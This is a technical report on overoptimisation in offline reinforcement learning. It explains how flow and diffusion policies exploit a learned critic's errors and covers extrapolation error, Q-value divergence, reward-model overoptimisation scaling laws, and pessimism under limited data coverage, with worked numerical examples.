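# Overoptimisation of learned value functions by generative policies in offline reinforcement learning

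## Learning from fixed data with a critic and a generative policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses a numerical reward to learn how to make a sequence of decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed collection of recorded experience and takes no actions of its own until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* why this is useful. In robotics, healthcare and autonomous driving, letting a half-trained program experiment is expensive or dangerous, and a complex task may need more data than fresh experiments can supply.

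A common design has two learned parts, a critic and a policy. The critic is a neural network that estimates how much total reward will follow from a given action. The policy produces the actions, and some procedure steers it toward those the critic rates highly. The critic's estimates are least reliable for actions that are not in the dataset. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy is optimised too far against these estimates, so that the critic's score keeps rising while the reward the policy actually earns stalls or falls. The policies considered here are diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into an action over several steps.

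### The decision problem and the critic

Take a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle. At each step it is in some state s (its position, heading and speed) and takes an action a (a steering command). The environment then yields a reward r, perhaps 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and moves the robot to a next state s′. A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

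r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. The goal is to learn a policy with the highest possible average return.

Write Q^π(s,a) for the average return when the robot takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. This quantity obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation. The value of an action now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next:

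Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · average of Q^π(s′,a′), with a′ ∼ π(·|s′)

Nobody knows Q^π in advance. The critic Q(s,a) approximates it, and the usual way to train a critic is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which turns the recursion into a loss. The training data are a dataset D of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy, written μ, is whatever produced the actions in D: a human operator, a hand-written script, an earlier learned policy, or some mixture of these. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, give the loss in its standard form:

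L = average over D of [ Q(s,a) − ( r + γ Q̄(s′,a′) ) ]², with a′ ∼ π(·|s′)

Here Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic that is held fixed during each update while Q moves toward the target. Suppose the critic assigns a steering command a value of 0.5, the recorded reward was 0, and the target network assigns the policy's next command a value of 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so the update raises the critic's value from 0.5 toward 0.792.

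That target contains an estimate, not an observed outcome. Training a critic on its own estimates is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from single transitions without waiting for a run to end, and evaluate a policy other than the one that collected the data. However, Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that biases in the estimates compound over many steps, which does not happen in ordinary supervised learning, where the targets are observations.

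The most important detail of the loss is that the next action a′ comes from the policy, while s, a, r and s′ come from the dataset. If the policy proposes an action that the dataset doesn't contain for state s′, the target depends on the critic's value for a state-action pair it was never trained on. Q-learning, a close relative, replaces the policy's action with the one that has the highest critic value. The target becomes r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over all actions, including those not in the dataset.

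### What goes missing offline

Online, this problem largely corrects itself, because an inflated value leads the robot to try the overrated action. Suppose the critic overrates a hard left turn. The policy shifts toward hard left turns, and the robot makes one and hits the obstacle. The transition enters the data with a low reward, and the next updates pull the estimate down.

Many online methods also reuse old data by keeping past transitions in a replay buffer and training on all of them, including those from much earlier policies. Levine and colleagues call this off-policy learning and distinguish it from offline learning because off-policy methods keep adding transitions from each new policy, whereas an offline dataset never changes. An off-policy method and an offline method can therefore use the same loss and still behave very differently.

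In offline training, the robot never makes the hard left turn, so the critic has to extrapolate the turn's value from other actions. The error in that value, called extrapolation error, can persist throughout training. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that the policy can exploit the values of out-of-distribution actions, those the dataset rarely or never contains in similar states, because real experience never corrects these values. Some methods use pessimism, which means deliberately estimating low values where data are scarce. Others keep the policy close to the data, which requires a model of what the data contain.

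### Behaviour cloning and its averaging problem

The simplest such model comes from behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the action recorded in each state. Supervised learning tends to make training stable, but the policy also reproduces the faults of whoever collected the data. Behaviour cloning therefore usually serves as a starting point or a regulariser for training a better policy.

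How well the model works as an anchor depends on which distributions it can represent. For years the default in continuous control was a Gaussian (normal) distribution, with a network outputting a mean and a spread for each component of the action. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If half of the recorded drivers steered −1 (left) and half steered +1 (right), the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its most likely action is 0, which no driver chose and which leads straight into the obstacle. The density there is about 1.6 times the density at −1 or +1, the actions that work.

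The usual Gaussian policy is also limited because it treats the components of an action as independent given the state. If the drivers always paired a left turn with braking and a right turn with accelerating, the fitted policy would also produce left turns with acceleration.

A poor model of the data is a problem for imitation and a worse one for offline reinforcement learning, because a penalty that keeps the policy close to that model keeps it close to the wrong distribution of actions.

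### From noise to an action

Diffusion and flow policies avoid the averaging by representing the distribution indirectly, as a procedure for producing samples. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. To choose an action, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, commonly adding fresh randomness at each step. Nahim and colleagues say diffusion-based control takes 5 to 100 network evaluations per action. A flow model also turns noise into an action, but it follows a deterministic path and often needs only 1 to 5 evaluations.

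Training a flow policy by flow matching is a short procedure. Take a recorded pair (s, a) from the dataset. Draw a noise vector x₀ of the same size as the action from a standard Gaussian, and a time u uniformly between 0 and 1. Mix the two in proportion to get a point on the straight line between them, xᵤ = (1 − u) x₀ + u a. Then train a network v, the velocity field, to output the direction of that line:

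L = average of ‖ v(s, xᵤ, u) − (a − x₀) ‖²

Many such lines pass through or near the same point on their way to different actions, so the network learns the average direction at each point and time. Averaging works here, despite the trouble it caused the Gaussian, because the flow averages directions at each time u, and the position xᵤ gives more information about the final action as u grows.

To sample an action, draw fresh noise x₀ and follow the velocity from u = 0 to u = 1. The simplest numerical scheme, Euler's method, divides the interval into K equal steps and repeats x ← x + v(s, x, u)/K. For the obstacle example the ideal velocity has an exact formula,

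v = ( tanh( u x / (1 − u)² ) − x ) / (1 − u),

so the journey is easy to trace by hand. With K = 4 and starting noise 0.5, the successive positions are 0.5, 0.375, 0.305, 0.425 and 1.000. The sample first drifts toward the middle, since at that stage either action could be the destination, and then turns decisively toward +1. Starting noise of −0.5 gives the mirror image and ends at −1. With enough steps every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1, so the policy steers left half the time and right half the time, as the drivers did. With only four steps, a start very close to zero can still go wrong: 0.01 ends at about 0.11, more or less at the obstacle.

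Given the noise, nothing about this path is random. The policy is stochastic only because the starting noise is.

Flow and diffusion policies are easy to sample from, but the probability that they would produce a particular action is hard to compute. A Gaussian policy, by contrast, has a formula for this probability. Much of the technical work on improving flow and diffusion policies goes into getting around this difficulty.

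### Improving on the data while staying near it

A cloned flow policy reproduces the data, good and bad alike. To do better, the policy has to favour actions with high Q, and to stay out of trouble it has to remain where the critic has seen data. Most methods in this area start from an objective that trades off the two aims. In each state, choose the policy that maximises

average of Q(s,a) over a ∼ π(·|s) − (1/τ) · KL( π(·|s) ‖ μ(·|s) )

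The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ) over actions that π produces. It is zero when the two distributions match and becomes very large when π often produces actions that μ almost never does. The inverse temperature τ sets how strongly the policy follows the critic. A penalty or constraint like this is called behaviour regularisation.

The objective has an exact solution:

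π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp( τ Q(s,a) ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Since log π* = log μ + τQ − log Z, one can substitute for Q in the objective, which then becomes (1/τ) log Z(s) − (1/τ) KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π*.

So the best policy under this objective is the behaviour policy μ with each action's probability reweighted by the exponential of τ times its score. At τ = 0 every weight equals 1, so the policy is μ itself, which is pure imitation. As τ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring action that μ can produce. Suppose μ picks a common action 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and the critic scores them 1 and 2. The rare action's share rises to 23% at τ = 1 and to 94% at τ = 5.

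An action that μ never produces keeps probability zero however large τ is. This offers limited protection in practice, because μ is a fitted model, and fitted models tend to assign a little probability to actions that are not in the data. At τ = 5, if the critic overrates such an action by 2, the formula multiplies its weight by an extra factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Nahim and colleagues call the solution an idealised target because it assumes access to the true Q-function.

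The formula also does not provide a way to sample actions from π*. The constant Z(s) involves an integral over all actions, and the density of μ is unavailable for the reason given above. Getting a usable policy out of a critic is called policy extraction. Some methods train the policy further, while others adjust or select its samples when the agent acts.

Notation varies between papers. This report's τ is β in Nahim and colleagues' survey. Zhou and colleagues instead use β for the weight on the penalty, so τ is their 1/β, and increasing their β makes the policy more cautious.

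### How the field keeps score

Two collections of simulated tasks supply most of the numbers in this literature. The older is D4RL, from Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator in which to test the finished policy. The scores are normalised:

score = 100 × (policy's return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

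A score of zero therefore matches an agent that acts uniformly at random, and 100 matches a reference expert. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135, so a policy that earns 6,000 scores about 51. A policy that beats the reference scores above 100. The basis for the expert return varies by task. In the locomotion tasks it is an agent trained online, in the simple two-dimensional mazes it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and in AntMaze it is an estimate of the maximum possible score.

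In the locomotion datasets, "medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything in the replay buffer up to the point where a policy reached that level, and "medium-expert" is half expert data and half worse data. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it, so the score amounts to a success percentage. AntMaze also tests what Fu and colleagues call stitching. If one recorded run goes from A to B and another from B to C, a learner can combine them into a route from A to C that appears nowhere in the data. TD learning is well suited to this because it passes the value of reaching C back through B to A.

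*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a newer and harder benchmark, built for policies that must reach any goal on request. Its 85 datasets cover mazes, ball dribbling, drawing, and a robot arm that stacks cubes, opens drawers and solves button puzzles. The longest maze tasks take about 3,000 steps. Some datasets contain only short fragments of routes, and others only noisy random exploration. The score is the success rate averaged over five test goals. Work on ordinary offline reinforcement learning uses the "singletask" variants, which fix one goal and recompute the rewards for it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses these variants and ends an episode when the agent reaches its goal. A score of 50 on OGBench means half the attempts succeeded, while a 50 on a D4RL running task means a return halfway between random and expert.

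In both benchmarks, the policy can always be checked in a simulator, which a hospital or a factory would not have. Fu and colleagues objected that earlier work had used the simulator to tune settings, which makes offline methods look better than they would be in real use. They set aside separate tasks for tuning. Their objection is fairly strong for τ, whose best value depends on how far the critic's errors extend.

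### Action chunks

Many recent policies, above all in robotics, produce several actions at once. An action chunk is a sequence of h consecutive actions that the policy outputs together and the robot then carries out in order without looking again. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, train the critic on chunks as well. Its target adds up the h recorded rewards and then bootstraps once:

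r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h Q̄(s_h, next chunk)

Each update now propagates value back h steps instead of one. Adding up several recorded rewards usually introduces a bias, because the current policy might not have taken the actions that earned them. Here the critic receives those actions as input, which removes the bias. Action chunks also suit data from human operators and scripts, whose actions often depend on what they were just doing as well as on the present state.

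But chunking raises the dimension of the action space. The AntMaze robot has eight joints, so one action is eight numbers and a chunk of five is forty. Dividing each number's range into ten bins gives 10⁸ cells for single actions and 10⁴⁰ for chunks. A million recorded examples, even if all of them came from the same state, could reach at most 1% of the single-action cells and practically none of the chunk cells. The critic still learns from only one number per example. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) warns that when rewards are sparse, this signal may be too weak to tell apart chunks with different consequences. Chunking also requires a more expressive policy. According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), Gaussian policies are generally not expressive enough for distributions over chunks. This is one reason chunking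 and flow policies so often appear together.

Recorded chunks are also spread unevenly through this enormous space, because real movements are smooth and coordinated, so the forty numbers vary together. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the chunks that the data support in a given state as a curved surface of much lower dimension inside the full space. A critic can be exactly right everywhere on that surface and still give arbitrary values just off it. In the paper's smallest example, an action has two components, u and v, and all the data lie on the line v = 0. The critics Q₁ = u + 0.75v and Q₂ = u − 0.75v agree on every recorded action, but Q₁ rises as v increases, while Q₂ falls. No amount of further data on the line would show which critic, if either, is right.

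## Why maximising a learned critic selects its errors

A critic's errors reach the policy through bootstrapped targets and policy extraction. *Q-Flow* (2026) notes that when the policy chooses an out-of-distribution action, the bootstrapped target relies on the critic's value for that action. During policy extraction, any procedure that looks for high scores will find overrated actions and pass over underrated ones.

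Choosing the action with the highest score leads to overestimation even if the critic is right on average. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 on average. With 100 actions it will be about 2.51, and with 1,000 about 3.24. Bootstrapping then compounds the overestimate. If every target overstates the value of the next action by b, the error in Q builds up to γb + γ²b + …, or γb/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an overstatement of 0.1 per step becomes 9.9.

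*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) gives a two-state example of the second route without the first. The agent receives a reward of 1 for taking action a₁ in state s₀ and nothing otherwise. The dataset holds the two transitions of the best policy: a₁ leads from s₀ to s₁, and a₀ leads back. The learner values an action by averaging over the recorded states in which the agent took it, giving similar states more weight. Its targets use only recorded actions, so at γ = 0.99 it correctly learns values of 50.25 for a₁ in s₀ and 49.75 for a₀ in s₁. But each action appears only once in the dataset, so the learner assigns it the same value in both states. It therefore wrongly prefers a₁ in s₁, and its policy fails.

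### Three experiments on fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the term extrapolation error and traced the problem to three causes. The simplest is that the dataset lacks some state-action pairs. The second is that, in a stochastic environment, a finite sample of next states misrepresents the transition probabilities. The third is that the training loss gives most weight to the state-action pairs that are common in the dataset, which may not be the ones the current policy prefers.

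They tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). A DDPG policy outputs a single action per state and is trained by following the critic's gradient towards actions with higher estimated value. In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second, freshly initialised agent learned from that data alone.

- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of noise added to its actions, and the second then learned from everything in the buffer. The noise was there to give broad coverage.
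- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side from the same growing buffer, to which only the first agent contributed.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent supplied a million expert transitions.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the concurrent experiment, the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset, yet the second still fell well short in every trial, while the first agent's values stayed stable. The first agent's only advantage was that its own actions entered the buffer, where bad outcomes could correct its estimates.

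In the imitation experiment, the second agent was trained only on expert behaviour, which left most actions unseen. It soon moved to non-expert actions that the critic overrated, and it never learned the task. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained ordinary DDPG on 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour on two toy problems, a pendulum and a two-joint arm, and it learned both. When a learner's actions are unrestricted, coverage can matter more than the quality of the behaviour, though random actions only cover the space when the problem is this small.

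### Restricting the actions

When states and actions fit in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset never updates the entry for an unrecorded action, so the entry keeps its arbitrary initial value. The algorithm therefore solves a different problem, in which every unrecorded action ends the run with that value as its reward. Taking the maximum in the target only over actions recorded in s′ fixes this. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, with data recorded as complete runs, this method finds the best policy that stays within the data. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the policy that collected the data.

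With continuous actions, almost no action occurs twice, so the restriction to actions recorded in s′ has to become a restriction to actions similar to those in the data. Their algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that decodes random vectors into samples, trained to imitate the recorded actions. To act, BCQ draws ten actions from the VAE. A second network shifts each one by at most Φ in each component, toward higher critic values, and the agent executes the highest-scoring result. The same procedure supplies a′ during training, so the restriction applies to both acting and training. BCQ also trains two critics and computes its targets from 0.75 times the lower value plus 0.25 times the higher. If the critics give an action 6 and 10, the target uses 7.

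With one sample and Φ = 0, BCQ is behaviour cloning. As the number of samples and Φ grow, it approaches unrestricted Q-learning. On the expert data, raising Φ lowered the return and made the value estimates less stable, as one would expect if the policy was moving away from the data toward actions with overestimated values.

BCQ matched or beat the average return of the data in all three experiments and in a fourth, where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to the rest of its actions. Plain cloning was better only on the clean expert data. However, with slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates became unstable on some HalfCheetah runs after 750,000 updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the VAE was producing actions unlike those in the data. If so, BCQ's restriction to actions like those in the data is only as reliable as its generative model.

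### When values grow without limit

The sum γb/(1 − γ) can be large but is finite, so values diverge only if the overstatement itself keeps growing. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) identify a feedback loop that makes it grow, which they call self-excitation.

An update on a single transition raises Q(s,a) toward a target that contains Q(s′,a′), and the same network weights produce both values. Suppose that raising Q(s,a) by δ also raises Q(s′,a′) by cδ. The gap between target and estimate then changes by (γc − 1)δ. If c is below 1/γ, the gap shrinks and learning converges, but if c is larger, the target rises faster than the estimate and the gap grows. In a small two-layer network, Yue and colleagues found points far from the updated one where c was about 4.5. At γ = 0.99, raising the estimate by 0.1 would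 then widen the gap by about 0.35, and the next update would use a higher target.

For a whole dataset, c becomes a matrix. Let u be the vector of gaps across all transitions and η the learning rate. Once the policy's preferred actions have settled, each step multiplies u by I + ηA, where

A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

X is the set of recorded state-action pairs, and X* contains each next state paired with the policy's action there. G is the neural tangent kernel. Each of its entries is the inner product of the critic's gradients at two inputs, which measures how much an update at one input changes the value at the other. Training diverges if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. In the experiments, raising γ pushed the largest eigenvalue above zero, and the runs where it was positive diverged.

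The theory also predicts when a run will fail. In one test, every reward was zero, so every true value was zero. The dataset held 100 random state-action pairs, and the critic was a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent. In this case, the theory predicts that 1/Q falls linearly with training steps. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, where the run failed because the network's values were no longer valid numbers. Values grow more slowly with Adam, the more common optimiser. On D4RL tasks, a three-layer critic's values grew roughly as the cube of training time.

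The loop pushes the policy towards extreme actions. A standard network with rectified linear units is nearly linear far from the data, so its kernel value between a data point and a distant point grows in proportion to the distance. Small updates on the data therefore produce large changes at the edge of the action range. The policy moves there, and the targets then use those extreme actions. Layer normalisation interrupts this process by shifting each layer's activations to zero mean and rescaling them to a fixed length before the nonlinearity, so making a large input ten times larger hardly changes the output. Yue and colleagues show that, for a two-layer network, the kernel then stays below a constant however distant the second point is. They offer the link from this bound to the eigenvalues as an intuition.

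Diffusion-QL trains a diffusion policy to choose actions the critic rates highly, while a behaviour-cloning term keeps the policy near the data. In the large AntMaze maze, with a weight of 0.5 on the cloning term, the policy first learned to reach the goal, but then the critic's values diverged and the success rate fell to zero. A weight of 10 kept the values stable, but the policy imitated poor data too closely and never got through the maze. With layer normalisation in the critic and a weight of 0.5, the policy learned to reach the goal and kept reaching it.

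Over six AntMaze datasets, Diffusion-QL averaged 75.4 at its best checkpoint but only 29.6 over its last ten. On one medium maze, it fell from 79.8 to zero. Picking the best checkpoint requires a simulator, so 29.6 is closer to what a user without one would get. The version with layer normalisation averaged 80.8 over its last ten checkpoints. Part of the improvement came from sampling successful runs more often when training the policy, and without this the average was 73.1.

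Layer normalisation also helped when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, and every method they tried diverged, including conservative Q-learning, which lowers the critic's values on unseen actions. Adding layer normalisation raised conservative Q-learning's total score over the nine tasks from about 50 to 300, which is still only about 33 per task. On the full locomotion datasets, layer normalisation made little difference. The analysis assumes that the target network is an exact copy of the critic, whereas most practical methods use a slowly moving average, and it does not explain why the policy's actions settle.

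### A stable critic and a falling return

A critic's values can stay finite and still be wrong. Suppose that in a single state the behaviour policy μ is Normal(0,1) and the true value of action a is a − a²/4, so the best action is 2, with a value of 1. The critic has learned the straight line Q(a) = a. This is a reasonable fit, since the least-squares line through the data also has a slope of 1, and a constant term would not change which actions the policy prefers. The critic overrates each action by a²/4, which is 0.25 at a = 1 and 4 at a = 4.

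The optimal policy from the previous section is proportional to exp(−a²/2) · exp(τa). Completing the square gives Normal(τ, 1), so raising τ increases the policy's mean without changing its variance. The critic's average score for this policy is τ. The policy's true average value is τ − (τ² + 1)/4, because the average of a² is τ² + 1. Its KL divergence from μ is τ²/2.

| τ | Critic's claim | True value | KL from μ |
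|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | −3.25 | 18 |

The policy performs best at τ = 2. At τ = 4 it is no better than imitation, but the critic scores it 4 points higher. The critic's score rises at a constant rate with τ, so it doesn't show where the policy starts to get worse. More data from μ would help only slowly, because about 32 in a million actions drawn from μ exceed 4, while half of the policy's actions do at τ = 4.

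The gain over imitation is τ − τ²/4. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence gives τ = √2·d, and so

true gain = √2·d − d²/2

The first term is the critic's prediction, and the second is its error, which grows with the square of d. The peak is at d = √2, or τ = 2.

### Overoptimisation curves from language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve of the same form, d(α − βd), to language models, and the term overoptimisation comes from this work. They studied how far one can optimise a language model against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned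 from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

Gao and colleagues optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N, which has since been applied to robot policies with a critic as the judge. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the language model's distance d from its starting point grew. The form d(α − βd) fitted best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) fitted reinforcement learning. They chose the first form using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they checked it at N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second form also describes methods that train no separate reward model, and that it had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

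The worked example reweights the whole distribution, yet it gives the best-of-N form. This is because the largest of N normal draws lies near √(2 log N) and the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so for large N the chosen action is also near √2·d.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two sources of loss. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, some of the optimisation selects noise. When the noise and the true reward have equal variance, only half of the proxy's gain is a gain in true reward, but the true reward still rises with the proxy however hard one optimises. The true reward falls only if its relation to the proxy changes outside the training data, as when a reward model learns to score longer answers higher and the policy then writes extremely long ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to this change. It accounts for all of the loss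 in the worked example, because the critic there has no noise and has the correct slope at zero.

Larger proxies had smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. Its effect was like that of early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

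More data raises the peak gold score, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove two limits for an idealised problem with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ. A policy at KL divergence K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), and a policy informed by M comparisons can gain at most roughly σ√(2 log M). The gain predicted by the critic in the worked example, τ = √(2·KL), equals the first limit when σ = 1. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. That 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

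### What changes when the proxy is bootstrapped

A reward model stays fixed as the policy changes, but a bootstrapped critic changes too, because each new policy supplies new actions a′ to its targets. A critic trained alongside a policy at τ = 4 therefore has different errors from one trained at τ = 2, so increasing τ in offline reinforcement learning does not trace a single curve for one fixed critic.

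A critic's error about one action also spreads to the values of every state that leads to that action, whereas a reward model's error about a strange answer affects only that answer's score. At τ = 2 in the worked example, the critic overestimates the policy's value by 1.25. If every state were like this one, the error would build up to about 124 at γ = 0.99. A uniform error would not change any decision, but the inflation varies from state to state because coverage does. The policy can therefore learn to use ordinary actions to reach the states whose values are most inflated. A KL penalty on the actions will not detect this, because each of those actions is common in the data.

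Distance from the data also accumulates over a run. A KL divergence of 2 at each of 100 steps adds up to 200, whereas the largest in Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments was about 10.

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney et al., 2021) measured how much repeated bootstrapping hurts performance. Its one-step method trains a critic to evaluate the behaviour policy, whose actions are in the data, and then improves the policy once. The improved policy can still exploit the critic's errors, but the critic never has to evaluate that policy. The iterative version alternates between updating the critic and updating the policy, with the same kind of KL penalty. On medium-quality Hopper data, the one-step method scored 83.3 and the iterative one 54.2. On Walker2d, the scores were 85.6 and 75.4.

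Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why the iterative method usually does worse than the one-step method. The dataset provides less information about a policy the further it moves from the behaviour policy μ, and each round of improvement exploits errors that carry over to the next. On random HalfCheetah data, however, the iterative method scored 16.3 and the one-step method 6.9. Random actions cover the action space better, so the critic can evaluate new policies more reliably, and a single improvement on random behaviour achieves little.

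### Whether an expressive policy helps

A more expressive policy can fit critic errors that cover smaller regions of the action space. Suppose a fitted behaviour model gives 0.01% of its probability to a small region that the critic overrates by 2, and all other actions score the same. At τ = 5, that region receives 69% of the policy's probability. A Gaussian policy cannot represent a narrow spike next to a broad distribution, so it must either concentrate on the spike or mostly ignore it. A flow or diffusion policy can represent both, so it can place the full 69% on the overrated region.

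Generative policies can also produce actions outside the allowed range. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) reports that one design for a one-step flow policy often did this early in training. Clipping the actions back into range meant that the policy's output no longer matched the action in the critic's target, and training became unstable.

However, an expressive model proposes fewer unseen actions in the first place. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) fitted several models to two-dimensional actions that fell into four clusters. The Gaussian peaked in the middle, where there were almost no data. A VAE, the type of model BCQ uses, found the clusters but also produced a noticeable number of samples outside them. A diffusion model mostly stayed inside the clusters with 50 steps but did worse with 10, while a flow model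 needed only 10. The comparison didn't include a critic, so it tests only how well each model imitates the data, not what happens once τ rises.

The experiments above suggest that the policy's expressiveness matters less than the critic. DDPG's policy is about as inexpressive as possible, since it can output only one action per state, yet its values were unstable or diverged in all three of Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments. Diffusion-QL has a far richer policy but still collapsed on AntMaze. Without the extra sampling of successful runs, the same kind of diffusion policy averaged 73.1 there when its critic had layer normalisation.

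## Judging whether the data can support a better policy

Even a stable critic still can't make up for experience missing from the dataset. Whether any method can safely beat imitation depends first on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take there.

### Coverage as a ratio

Write d^π(s,a) for the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted by γ. Write d^D(s,a) for that pair's share of the dataset. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure the coverage of π by the smallest number C^π for which

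d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a) ≤ C^π for every s and a

If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, its C is at least 10. C equals 1 only when the data have exactly the policy's distribution, and it is infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that the data could never contain. The constant for the best policy is C*. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), when C* is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

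Much of the older theory required a single bound to hold for every policy at once, which is far more demanding. In a task with 20 binary decisions where every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are 2²⁰ possible final decisions, about a million, and for each of them some policy reaches it every time. At least one makes up no more than a millionth of the recorded final decisions, so the all-policy constant is at least a million. Yet if half the recorded runs come from the best policy, C* is at most 2. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the usual assumptions by strength and describes coverage of one optimal policy as arguably the weakest that still allows accurate learning of the optimal value.

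With continuous actions such as steering angles, the ratio C is infinite for a policy that always outputs one exact angle if the recorded angles follow a smooth distribution. A guarantee then requires either an assumption that similar actions have similar values or a policy that spreads its probability over a range of actions.

The KL-regularised policy has that spread, but it needs more coverage as τ increases. In the earlier example, where the behaviour policy μ took the better action 10% of the time, the ratio for that action is 2.3 at τ = 1 and 9.4 at τ = 5. Over ten such choices in a row, each leading to a new state, the ratios multiply to more than 4,000 even at τ = 1.

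### Ten thousand trials against two

Suppose there is one state, one decision, and a reward between 0 and 1. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.60, and two trials of action B, both with a reward of 1. A learner that chooses the action with the higher average reward will pick B.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n trials is likely to be from the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). At δ = 0.05 this gives:

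| Action | Trials | Average | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.586 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.960 | 0.040 |

A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds and picks A. Action B would need 11 trials, all with a reward of 1, before its lower bound passed A's.

If B's true mean is 0.9, this caution lowers the expected reward by 0.3 per decision. Further training cannot recover the loss, because the dataset will never contain a third trial of B. But suppose that B gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Both trials would give 1 with probability 1/16, and a learner that chose B on that evidence would lose an average of 0.35 per decision. With 20 such actions, each tried twice, the chance that at least one gives 1 both times is about 72%.

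The case for pessimism rests on a short chain of inequalities. Let b(a) be the width for action a, a* the best action and â the action with the highest lower bound. If the true means all lie within their intervals, then

true value of â ≥ lower bound of â ≥ lower bound of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2b(a*)

The learner therefore loses at most 2b(a*), however poorly the data cover the other actions. If A is the best action, the loss is at most 0.027. If B is the best, the bound is 1.92, which is useless when rewards cannot exceed 1. (For all the intervals to hold together, the learner should divide δ by the number of actions. That widens them slightly and does not change the choice here.)

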